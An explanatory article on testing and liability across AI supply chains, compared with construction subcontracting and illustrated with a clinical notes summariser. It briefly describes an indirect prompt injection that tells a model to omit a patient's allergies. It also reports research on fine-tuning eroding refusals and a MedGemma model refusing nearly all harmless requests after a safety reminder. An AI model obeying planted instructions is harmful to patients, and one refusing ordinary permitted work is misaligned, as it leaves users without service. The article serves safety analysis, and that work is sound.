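# Who Invests in Safety Testing among AI Developers, Fine-Tuners, Application Builders and Deployers

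## The firms behind an AI product and the comparison with construction

An AI product usually passes through several firms before anyone uses it. One firm trains a large general-purpose model, others adapt the model and build software around it, and a hospital, bank or other organisation then uses that software. Researchers call this an AI supply chain or value chain. Any firm in the chain can check the product for unsafe behaviour or leave the checking to another firm. Construction firms have divided up work in a similar way for much longer, passing on tasks and risks by contract, so construction is a useful comparison for studying what happens to safety when many firms share one product.

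### Four layers in one product

One example of an AI product is software that summarises doctors' notes. A patient with a long illness may have years of notes, letters and test results on file. The software reads them and drafts a short summary, which a doctor checks before relying on it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) explains its subject with a similar product, an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation supplies a language model for the app, and another trains the model further on data from two hospitals.

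The notes summariser involves four layers of firms. The base-model developer trains the general-purpose language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. The fine-tuner trains that model further, typically on a much smaller dataset, which for this product would be medical. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The application builder writes the model's standing instructions, connects it to the record system, designs the screen that the doctor sees, and sells the product. The deployer is the hospital. Upstream means towards the base-model developer, and downstream means towards the hospital. A bad summary may hurt the patient most, but the patient is not a party to any of the contracts.

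Papers use different terms for these firms. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) has the same four layers but calls the application builder an "integrator". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model and "user" for the hospital or bank. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another firm's model, so the term covers both fine-tuners and many application builders.

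The four layers are also a simplification, because chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers contribute too. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. It describes a network rather than a line, because firms often supply one another in loops.

### What passes between the firms

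A developer can give other firms access to its model in two ways. If it releases the weights, another firm can run and alter the model on its own machines. If it offers only an API, a connection through which other programs send text and receive the model's reply, the weights stay with the developer. The choice affects what each firm can test. Williams and colleagues note that a firm with the weights can make larger changes than one that fine-tunes through an API, and may be better placed to find and fix the risks of those changes. However, the developer can see less of what happens to the model once the weights are released.

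Developers pass documentation along with a model to the firms that build on it. For example, Google publishes a model card for MedGemma 1, a version of its general model Gemma 3 with further training on medical text and images. The *MedGemma 1 model card* describes the training data and reports benchmark scores and the results of Google's safety evaluations. Teichmann describes how an application builder uses such a card to assess risks and then to write instructions for the hospital. Logs of the system's behaviour can provide information to firms earlier in the chain. Firms may also use documents to assign work. On its *MedGemma* overview page, Google instructs developers to validate an adapted model's performance before they put it into production.

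Money mostly moves upstream. The hospital pays the application builder, which pays the model's developer an access fee. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, distinguishes fees that rise with use from subscriptions built around a fixed sum. The developer can also earn money from fine-tuning. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer sells both the model and the computing for fine-tuning, while the customer contributes specialist data and expertise.

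Google supplies MedGemma "as is" under its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which require any firm that passes the model on to bind its own customers to the same use restrictions.

One firm can occupy several layers, and the arrangement varies among medical products. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (2025) describes a tool at Severance Hospital in Seoul built on Meta's Llama 3. The Korean company Saltlux had trained Llama 3 further for Korean. A project team then trained Saltlux's version on medical text, and finally on 300 examples each of emergency discharge summaries and pre-anaesthetic assessments. The hospital owns the final model jointly with another company, PHI Digital Healthcare. Stanford Medicine, by contrast, built its own tool, ChatEHR, on outside firms' models, and its own clinicians use it, according to *Adoption and Use of LLMs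 at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026).

| Layer | MedGemma | Severance Hospital's drafting tool | Stanford's ChatEHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Google | Meta | Several outside firms |
| Fine-tuner | Google | Saltlux, then the project team | None reported |
| Application builder | Any firm that builds on the model | The project team | Stanford |
| Deployer | That firm's customers | Severance Hospital | Stanford |

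The overlaps affect testing. An independent application builder might hope that the hospital will catch a faulty summary, but Stanford is both the builder and the hospital, so it can't leave that check to a separate customer.

### Testing, red-teaming and incident disclosure

Testing is any planned check for unsafe behaviour, before or after release. For example, Shah and colleagues at Stanford checked statements in ChatEHR's summaries against the patient's record. They counted a statement as a hallucination if nothing in the record supported it, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it, as when a summary gives a laboratory value of 5.0 and the record has 3.5. They estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary.

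Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system behave unsafely. A red-teamer working on the notes summariser might plant a line in a scanned referral letter telling the model to omit the patient's allergies, then check whether the summary leaves them out. Security specialists call this technique indirect prompt injection. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, warns that an attacker could use the technique to extract personal data.

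Incident disclosure means telling other layers, a regulator or the public about a harm, a near miss or a discovered flaw. Suppose a doctor notices, just before prescribing penicillin, that the summary has omitted the patient's penicillin allergy. The firms upstream and every other hospital with the same software would want to know. In England, if the product counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must by law report serious incidents, including events that might have led to death, to the medicines and devices regulator. NHS England only encourages the organisations that deploy such products to report their safety concerns.

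### What "underprovided" means

A test or disclosure is underprovided when nobody does it although its benefit to everyone affected exceeds its cost. Those affected include the patient, the hospital, the firms upstream and all their other customers. Suppose a test costs *c* and has a total expected benefit *B*, which consists mainly of the losses it would avert. The firm able to run the test receives only *b*, its part of *B*. The test is worth doing if *B* > *c*, but the firm gains from it only if *b* > *c*, so underprovision is likely when *b* < *c* < *B*.

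Economists sometimes measure underprovision against other benchmarks. Tsoy compares safety investment with the level that would maximise the industry's profit and with the level that would maximise market welfare. Underprovision as defined above is broader, because a patient's injury counts in full even if no firm ever pays for it.

A test can be *not done* or *not published* without being underprovided. A hospital with no records in Welsh loses nothing by skipping a test on Welsh notes. A firm that publishes no result may have run the test and fixed what it found. Its silence is weak evidence that the test never happened, though the disclosure itself may be underprovided if others would have gained more from the result than it cost to share.

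*Done badly* is a judgement about a test's quality. If the worry is a missing allergy, grading summaries only on how well they read is a poor test. But a sensible test is often too small or too narrow to answer some further question. Before the Severance system went into use, two physicians graded 100 drafts of each document type. That is enough to learn whether the drafts are generally good, but an error that appears in one draft in a thousand has only about a one-in-ten chance of turning up in 100 drafts. Google reports that its safety evaluations of MedGemma used mainly English prompts, so a hospital whose notes mix Korean and English would need a different test. In each case, the larger or broader test has its own cost and benefit, and it may be underprovided even though the firm has done plenty of testing. Underprovision therefore has to be judged separately for each test and the failure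 it is meant to catch.

### How a building project divides the work

A building project starts with an owner, the person or organisation that wants the building and pays for it. The owner usually signs one main contract with a general contractor, who takes charge of the site and the schedule. The general contractor hires subcontractors for much of the work, such as the steel, roof, plumbing and wiring, and many of them hire subcontractors of their own. For example, an electrical firm may hire a fire-alarm specialist, who hires a crew to pull the cable.

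A contractor's tier is the number of contracts that separate it from the owner. In this example the general contractor is in the first tier, the electrical firm in the second, the alarm specialist in the third and the cable crew in the fourth. Each firm normally contracts only with whoever hired it and the firms it hires, so the owner may never learn the cable crew's name. Some owners hire the trades directly, but long chains are common on large jobs.

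In both construction and AI, defects can arise from the way different firms' work combines, even when each part is sound on its own. A plumber might cut a hole in a fire-resistant wall for a pipe, and an electrician might run a cable through the same hole. Both may meet the standards of their own trade, but if nobody seals the gap, the wall no longer holds back a fire. An inspector who looked only at the pipe and the cable would find nothing wrong. Something similar can happen to the notes summariser. The base model may summarise accurately, and the fine-tune may have improved its handling of medical terms, but if the application trims long records to fit the model's input limit, the page with the allergy may never reach the model. Reed and colleagues note more generally that some risks come from the interaction of technologies that different firms contribute, and appear only once the system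 is in use.

In both industries, contracts also largely determine who pays for a defect, and the firm that pays may not be the one that could have caught it most cheaply. Construction is also useful as a comparison because it has a long record of injuries, which researchers have compared with the way firms pass on work and risk. Other comparisons are possible, and Williams and colleagues looked for lessons in pharmaceuticals, aviation, chemicals and food.

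The comparison is imperfect because a general contractor runs the site and can stop the work, whereas Reed and colleagues argue that no single firm controls an AI supply chain or even has a complete picture of it. The scale also differs, since a plumber's work goes into one building while a base-model developer sells the same model many times. Williams and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, by late 2023. One upstream test could therefore protect thousands of products, which makes *B* very large, but it is unclear how much of that benefit the developer would receive as *b*.

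Faults are also harder to trace in AI than in construction. An investigator can open a wall and see whose pipe went through it. Hopkins and colleagues liken a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because nobody can easily separate what each ingredient contributed. A firm that expects never to be identified as the source of a fault has less reason to look for one, so AI may well be worse off in this respect.

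### The prediction

Testing is therefore likely to be missing where the firm able to run a test bears little of the loss that the test would prevent.

This is an inference from construction and economics, and researchers have so far studied its parts separately. Tsoy models what a provider gains from safety spending but does not discuss construction. Reed and colleagues analyse who knows and controls what in an AI supply chain, as a problem for regulators. The construction research concerns injured workers, and how a contractor behaves on site does not prove how a model developer will behave.

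In the prediction, a firm is "able" to run a test if it has the necessary access, whether to weights, patient records or users, and the skill to use it. What a firm "bears" is what remains after contracts, the law, insurance and lost custom have had their effect, and it includes what customers will pay for a safer product. A base-model developer that never faces a patient's claim might still test thoroughly if hospitals pay more for a well-tested model. In Tsoy's model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but a safer AI model can earn it higher fees. The provider may still invest too little, because the fees do not return the full benefit. Competing downstream firms, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, so there is no economic reason to expect underinvestment in every layer.

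The prediction would be weaker if firms that bear almost none of the loss routinely did expensive testing, or if firms that bear nearly all of it left large gaps in their testing. The main rival explanation for missing tests is ignorance. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk, as Reed and colleagues point out, or may never hear of one that another firm has found and kept confidential. Such a firm might not test even if it had to pay for every injury.

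## Listing the tests that each firm is able to run

The first step in applying the prediction is to list what each firm can see, what it can change and which failures it could find. This comes before any question about money, because a firm with good reason to test may still be unable to.

### What each layer can see and change

The table below gives the usual position when each layer is a separate firm.

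| Layer | Can see and change | Hazards only it can test for | Hazards it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Original training data, weights, safety training | Faults that trace back to the original data, such as private text the model has memorised | Effects of later training, of the finished software and of real use |
| Fine-tuner | Its own training data, and the weights or limited control of them through an API | Damage from its own training, including leaks of its own data | Faults in the original data, in the finished software and in real use |
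| Application builder | Standing instructions (the "system prompt"), tools, document search, filters, screen design | Faults in how those parts work together | Faults in either set of training data, and usually errors on live records |
| Deployer | Real records, real users, working practices, outcomes | Errors peculiar to its own records, and whether staff catch them | Faults in the training data or weights, and usually in the instructions |

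Whether only one layer can run a test in the third column depends on the contracts between firms. For example, a hospital can lend an application builder anonymised records, and the builder can then run tests that otherwise only the hospital could run. An organisation that fills two layers, as Stanford does with ChatEHR, can run the tests in both rows.

Finding a fault and fixing it also require different access. A hospital may discover that a model's summaries leave out allergies but be unable to retrain the model, while the developer, which could retrain it, may never hear about the problem. For every test, both the ability to find faults and the ability to fix them are worth recording.

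### Tests for the notes summariser

The easiest way to fill in the table for a real product is to start with a failure and list the parts that must be present for it to happen. To test for that failure, a firm needs all of those parts working together, or good copies of them.

A doctor who reads an AI summary of a patient's record may miss a penicillin allergy for several reasons. The base model may be poor at picking out allergies. The medical training may have taught it to write shorter summaries that leave them out. The application may have cut the relevant page before sending the record to the model. Or the summary may include the allergy, but in a corner of the screen where the doctor doesn't look. These causes need different tests, and no single firm is well placed to run them all.

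| Test | What the test needs | Who can run it | Who can fix a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise short invented notes and check that every allergy appears | Base model | Any firm with access to the model | Base-model developer, partly the fine-tuner |
| Run the same notes before and after the medical training | Both versions of the model | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |
| Search the output for passages copied from patients in the medical training data | Tuned model and that data | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |
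| Summarise a very long record with the allergy on an early page | Complete application | Application builder | Application builder |
| Hide an instruction in a scanned letter and see whether the model obeys it | Complete application | Application builder, or the hospital with permission | Application builder, partly the developer |
| Compare summaries with real records, local abbreviations included | Application and real records | Hospital | Application builder |
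| Put known errors into practice summaries and count how many the doctors catch | Application and doctors | Hospital | Hospital, and the builder through the screen design |

The hospital learns very little about the very long record from a pass on the first test, because the short notes never went through the part of the software that trims the input. No upstream firm can run a version of the last test, because no other firm has the hospital's doctors.

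### Why upstream results do not settle downstream safety

A test result describes the system that the firm tested, and it may no longer hold if another firm then changes the weights. Researchers have studied this mostly by checking whether models that developers trained to decline harmful requests still decline them after other firms fine-tune the models on harmless material.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two widely available collections of everyday questions and answers. They used 14,624 pairs from each collection, with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run five times and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each saved version 440 unsafe requests and counted the share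 it fulfilled. In every combination of model and dataset, this share was substantially higher than the original model's.

Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions did far less damage, which suggests that most of the problem comes from the new content rather than the mechanics of training. If so, a fine-tuner can't avoid the problem just by being careful with its software, and has to test how its particular data changed the model.

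Larger studies have found a less uniform pattern. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) examined parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which reduces computing costs by freezing the original weights and training a small addition. They applied four of these methods to four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using ordinary conversations as training data, and kept 235 usable variants. Each variant answered 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories and was scored on the percentage of its responses that were safe. Scores fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant.

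Results varied widely around that average. Gemma models became less safe in all 11 categories, while the Llama model barely changed. The two methods that make small adjustments inside the model generally maintained or improved safety, but the two that train an extra input placed before every request more often reduced it. Child abuse and adult content were among the categories that the original models handled best, and also among those where safety fell most. A fine-tuner that looked only at the overall score could easily miss these differences. In a further 96 variants trained on programming tasks, overall safety did fall significantly.

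*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Canadian group behind the first study, complicates that study's finding. The group trained four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes through the data and then less common. By the last pass, the two largest models gave harmful answers about as often as they had before training. The smallest gave them more often on average, and the fourth, which had started with a high rate, gave them less often.

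Medical fine-tunes vary as much. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, after ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions, gave harmful answers to between 33% and 38% of the prompts in three safety benchmarks. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 1 to 10 on how well they kept to medical ethics under pressure, and two medical models scored lower than the general models they came from (4.50 against 5.60, and 4.85 against 6.40). But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found no consistent difference between 14 medical models and their general-purpose counterparts when each was given 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts, which is what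 chance would produce. The smaller MedGemma model did worse than the matching Gemma model, and the larger one did better than its match.

Fine-tuning does not always lower a model's safety, but nobody can tell from the upstream result whether a given fine-tune has become safer or less safe, so somebody has to test it again. Fine-tuning a model, which makes the upstream result obsolete, also takes much less work than updating that result. Fraser and colleagues paid between $17 and $38 for a training run on one of OpenAI's models.

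These experiments are of limited use for the notes summariser, which will rarely be asked to write a death threat. A refusal score doesn't measure whether the model will omit an allergy. But the experiments do show that a behaviour the developer deliberately trained and measured may not survive another firm's training, and behaviours that nobody measured are probably no more robust.

#### A developer can sometimes test the fine-tune

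When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, the tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original. The log showed that OpenAI had evaluated the new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer. A developer that hosts fine-tuning can therefore run tests on the tuned model that it cannot run once it has released the weights.

OpenAI's check still covered only OpenAI's concerns. When the tuned models did comply with a request for hate speech, some of their replies were more toxic than the original model's. A usage-policy check also would not show whether a model fine-tuned for medical use had begun to leave out allergies.

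#### The measurements are unstable

A second test may also give a different result. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, two versions of the same model, trained with the same data and settings, fulfilled 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. They differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. Responses varied even within a single finished model. One responded to the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students with a reprimand on one attempt and with the abuse on another.

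The automated judges also introduce errors. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, the models answered safety prompts with a single letter or word too. Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe. A fine-tuner relying on it would have mistaken a model's lost ability to answer for a safety problem. Conclusions also changed with the choice of benchmark and judge.

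A fine-tuner can partly protect itself against misleading scores by testing the model before and after training with the same prompts and judge, repeating both runs, and having a person read a sample of the answers. If one firm reports a score of 80 and another reports 75 with a different judge, the five-point gap may come from the judges rather than the models.

### Failures that come from combining parts

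Some failures appear only when the components of an AI system are combined. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" for the way that components in an AI supply chain alter one another's inputs and effects. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. In its main example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. The language model then writes a response suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress.

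Neumann and Singh argue that both common kinds of audit handle such cases badly. An audit of the model alone never includes the database. An audit of the finished application may catch the bad outcome, but the auditor often can't tell which component caused it, and therefore which firm should act.

One measured example is the guardrail, a separate model that many applications use to screen requests or answers for unsafe content. Many applications also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The notes summariser might use it to choose pages from a long record. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the guardrails' verdicts on about 11% of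 the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guardrails judged answers instead, about 8% of verdicts changed.

Adding one document caused much of the effect. Giving the guardrails more time to reason, or warning them about the added text, helped only slightly. These figures come from tests with encyclopaedia passages and might be quite different for patient notes. A firm that sells a guardrail could test it thoroughly on plain requests and never see this problem. The application builder has both the guardrail and the documents, so it could find the problem in an afternoon.

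A well-meant instruction can also backfire with a particular model. Nakao and Takemoto added a short reminder to be responsible and avoid harmful content to the prompts of the 17 least safe models in their study. The average rate of violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. But Google's smaller MedGemma model began to refuse nearly everything, and its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. An application builder that added the reminder would find this problem as soon as it tried some ordinary requests, whereas Google could not have found it without knowing what the builder would write.

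Failures of this kind may go unnoticed for some time. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. At one company, a scheduled job replaced the program that converts documents into numerical codes for searching, but not the one that converts questions, so the two sets of codes no longer matched properly. For nine days, until a user complained, the search returned irrelevant documents and the language model wrote fluent answers based on them.

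In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its routine health checks. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Paul and Nandy included only multi-component systems with a documented cause, and their company cases came from a small number of organisations, so the 51% isn't an estimate for AI products in general. In a test system with six components, automatic quality checks on what the components passed to each other caught 73% of the silent failures that the researchers introduced.

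The application builder therefore has to test the combination of model, instructions, guardrails and search settings, and repeat the test when any part changes. The builder also has fewer combinations to test than an upstream firm. Suppose customers can choose among three models, four sets of instructions, two guardrails and five search settings, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 120 combinations. An upstream firm would have to test all 120 to cover its customers, while a builder has to test only the one it sells.

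### What a downstream firm needs from upstream

To test well, a fine-tuner or application builder has to know exactly which version of a model it has and when that version changes. It also needs the details of the upstream tests, including the prompts, the judge and the number of repeats, so that it can rerun them and compare the results. A list of known failures would show it where to look first. It also needs continued access to the earlier version to run a before-and-after test.

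Model documentation often lacks this information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In safety sections, developers frequently warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how anyone had tested it or which failures had occurred. They also rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had influenced their own, for instance by generating training examples. A downstream firm then can't tell where a model's refusal behavior came from or which other models' faults it may have inherited.

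Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for models with released weights. The developer would record:

- the model's ancestry, including any model that wrote its training data or graded its answers
- how people or other models trained it to behave safely
- what it did when testers made harmful requests directly, reworded them, framed them as fiction or built up to them over several turns
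- the size of the test set, the judge and the date
- known failures, and whatever nobody has tested

The safety findings in the proposed card apply "only to this specific release and checkpoint" (a checkpoint is one saved copy of the weights), not to derivative models. Anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. The template recommends at least a spot check of the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, even when the changes seem minor. The fine-tuning experiments support this limit on the findings well.

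For the notes summariser, the fine-tuner would issue a new card for the medical model instead of just attaching the base model's card. The application builder would then know that the refusal tests had been repeated, and might see under "not evaluated" that nobody had tested the model on records longer than 50 pages. That could be the most useful entry on the card, because it identifies a test the builder still has to run.

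One weakness of the proposal is that developers would fill in their own cards. Chae and colleagues accept that some would disclose selectively, though they hope that outside audits and checks by the hosting websites would limit this. They also did not design the card for closed models offered only through an API, whose customers also need version numbers and test details. Neumann and Singh warn that publishing a system's safety instructions could help attackers design ways around them, so some of this information is better shared privately.

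Downstream firms may need permission to run tests, as well as documents. OpenAI warned Fraser and colleagues partway through their tests of GPT-4o-mini that their account had apparently generated political campaign material. The likely cause was ten test prompts about promoting political beliefs. They couldn't resolve this before their deadline, so they dropped those prompts from the remaining runs. A hospital supplier that red-teams its own product through an API could have the same problem, and would benefit from agreeing on an exemption beforehand.

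### How the table goes wrong

One common mistake would be to assign a test to a firm that can't run it. Suppose the contract makes the hospital responsible for checking the summariser after every model update, because the hospital has the patients' records. If the application builder switches to a new model overnight and tells nobody, the hospital won't know that a check is due. It also can't compare the two versions, because the old one is gone. The test would never happen, even though the table lists a firm as responsible for it. To prevent this, the analyst can write beside each test exactly how the firm will get each thing it needs. If the hospital needs notice of updates and a week with access to both versions, the contract has to provide them, or the test should go to the builder.

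A test can also go unrun when two firms are both able to run it. The fine-tuner may leave the refusal tests to the application builder because only the builder knows what the product is for. The builder may assume that the fine-tuner ran them, since the fine-tuner changed the weights. Both firms can still point to the base model's good score. They could be further reassured by a message that usage-policy evaluations are complete, like the one in OpenAI's log, if they mistake those evaluations for a general safety check.

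The list should name one firm for each test, even where several could run it, and that firm should send the result to the others. Each entry should also give the version tested and the changes that require a new test. If the fine-tuner's entry for the refusal tests refers to last spring's model, the application builder can see that nobody has run them on the current one.

Some rows will have no firm to name. For example, an omission that occurs once in 100,000 summaries may never appear in one hospital's checks, and the application builder would notice a pattern only if many hospitals sent it their errors. These rows should stay in the table with the firm left blank, because deleting them would make the product look better tested than it is.

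## Tracing who pays when something goes wrong

A firm that can run a test also needs a reason to run it, and the most obvious one would be having to pay for harm that the test could have prevented. Finding out who pays takes some work, because each contract binds only two neighbouring firms and no single document shows who ultimately bears the loss.

Suppose the notes summariser leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient suffers lasting harm that a court values at $1 million. The patient sues the hospital and wins. The hospital tries to recover the money under its contract with the application builder, the builder under its contract with the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner under the terms on which it obtained the base model. At each step the analyst asks how much of its payment the firm can recover from the next one, and the firm bears the rest.

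Construction lawyers have names for the contract terms that decide this, and most of them have a counterpart in AI.

| Device | In construction | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | A subcontractor promises to cover claims against the general contractor | A customer promises to cover claims against its supplier, or the reverse |
| Flow-down clause | The general contractor must put the owner's safety rules into its subcontracts | A firm that passes on a model must bind its customers to the developer's use restrictions |
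| Liability cap | The contract limits what an owner can recover from a contractor | The contract limits what a customer can recover, often to the fees it has paid |
| Disclaimer | The owner takes no responsibility for the accuracy of its soil survey | The developer supplies the model "as is" |
| Additional insured | The subcontractor's insurance also covers the general contractor | The application builder's insurance also covers the hospital |

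The analyst has to read the actual contract, because standard forms differ. Khalef et al. (2021), in *Contract Risk Management*, compared three widely used US construction contracts and found that they assigned the same risks to different parties.

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from specified claims. In construction, a subcontractor usually makes this promise to the general contractor that hired it. SDV's *Construction Anti-Indemnity Statutes* (2024), a state-by-state survey by a US law firm, gives a typical clause, in which the subcontractor covers all claims "arising out of the performance of the work". That wording doesn't specify what happens if the general contractor was careless too. Lawyers distinguish three forms of indemnity by how they treat that situation.

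Suppose a falling plank injures a passer-by, who recovers $1 million from the general contractor.

| Form of indemnity | What the subcontractor covers | If it was 20% at fault | If it was not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Its own share of the fault | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Intermediate | The whole loss, if it was at fault at all | $1 million | Nothing |
| Broad | The whole loss, even if only the general contractor was at fault | $1 million | $1 million |

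In AI, customers often promise to cover their supplier's losses. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Replit's users, for example, must cover any loss it suffers "as a result of your use of the platform". That phrase doesn't limit the promise to losses the user caused, so it looks like a broad indemnity. Cursor's users must cover claims arising from unauthorised use, from breaches of the law or other people's rights, and from content they submit, which are mostly things a user controls. JetBrains' users must cover claims about the tool's outputs as well as their own inputs, although the model that JetBrains supplies also shapes those outputs. A court might read any of these clauses more narrowly.

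The difference in direction probably reflects bargaining power. A general contractor can insist on its own terms because it can choose among many roofers. A small software company can't insist on its terms with the developer of a leading model, even though it is the customer.

Some AI suppliers do give indemnities. OpenAI's terms for business customers include one for outputs, but Treude notes that it excludes customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A supplier could similarly make an indemnity conditional on testing. However, OpenAI's indemnity covers claims that an output infringes intellectual property, so it would not help a hospital whose patient had an allergic reaction.

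### Why most states restrict construction indemnities

Most US states have anti-indemnity statutes that make some of these promises unenforceable in construction contracts. Lawyers usually count about 45 such states, though the total depends on how they treat narrower statutes. According to SDV, Alabama and Maine have no such statute, Nevada's covers only residential construction, and North Dakota's mainly stops owners from passing on the cost of their own design errors.

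Nearly all the statutes prohibit the broad form, at least in ordinary cases. California, Illinois and New York also ban the intermediate form, while Georgia, Michigan and New Jersey allow it. Florida allows even a broad indemnity if the contract sets a commercially reasonable monetary limit and the limit is included in the bid documents.

SDV gives two reasons for the statutes. A firm indemnified for its own negligence has less incentive to take care, and general contractors can use their stronger bargaining position to force such indemnities on subcontractors.

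Suppose a general contractor could spend $5,000 to cover a floor opening and remove a 1% chance of a $1 million injury. The cover is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $10,000. But if a subcontractor has promised to pay for any injury, the general contractor saves nothing by preventing one. The subcontractor would gain from covering the opening but may have no authority over that part of the site.

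There are good replies to this argument. The general contractor still has to worry about delays, safety inspectors, its reputation and whether the subcontractor can pay. A well-informed subcontractor could also refuse to sign until somebody covers the hole, or charge so much for the indemnity that covering the hole is cheaper. The argument is therefore most convincing where subcontractors have little bargaining power or don't know about the danger, which is why the two reasons for the statutes belong together.

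The construction statutes do not apply to a licence for a language model, so an AI developer can still ask an application builder to cover losses caused by the developer's own negligence. Whether that promise is enforceable will depend on general contract law and any rules specific to AI.

### Flow-down clauses

An owner who wants safe methods on site has no contract with the cable crew in the fourth tier. The owner can still bind the crew through a flow-down clause, which requires the general contractor to put the owner's rules into its subcontracts, and each subcontractor to do the same. This works only if every firm copies the rules. If the electrical firm leaves them out, neither the alarm specialist nor the cable crew has agreed to them. A small crew may also agree to inspection or insurance duties it lacks the skill and money to carry out.

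Google's terms for MedGemma include a flow-down clause of this kind, which requires each firm to pass on the same use restrictions. But the hospital also needs the firms upstream to take on some obligations. It might want two weeks' notice of any change to the model so that it can repeat its checks. The application builder can safely promise this only if the developer has promised the builder at least as much notice.

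A builder that makes a promise to a hospital may not have a matching promise from the developer. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six consumer AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood on 6 November 2025. All six allowed the provider to change the service without notice. Business customers may get better terms. But if a builder doesn't, and an unannounced change causes its summariser to leave out a patient's allergies, the builder has broken its promise to the hospital and has no matching claim against the developer.

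### Liability caps

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from another, however large the loss. Suppose each firm behind the summariser has a valid claim against the next for everything it has paid, up to a cap. If a firm has paid *R* and the next firm's liability is capped at *C*, the first firm recovers the smaller of *R* and *C* and bears the rest.

With some invented but plausible caps, the patient's $1 million divides as follows.

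| Firm | Cap on what it owes | Pays | Recovers | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | None, because the patient agreed to no cap | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Application builder | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Fine-tuner | $20,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Base-model developer | $5,000 | $5,000 | Nothing | $5,000 |

This calculation doesn't depend on who was at fault. Even if the omission were entirely due to the base model, the developer would bear 0.5% of the loss and the hospital 80%, although the hospital can't see the model's training data or change its weights.

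Liability caps in actual contracts can be very low. Anthropic's consumer terms, as Treude quotes them, limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid. A company that builds a product on Claude signs separate commercial terms, so the analyst would need to check those terms for the cap.

The best-known figures on how common such terms are come from TermScout, which rates the fairness of technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025, compares AI vendors with sellers of ordinary online software.

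| Contract term | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

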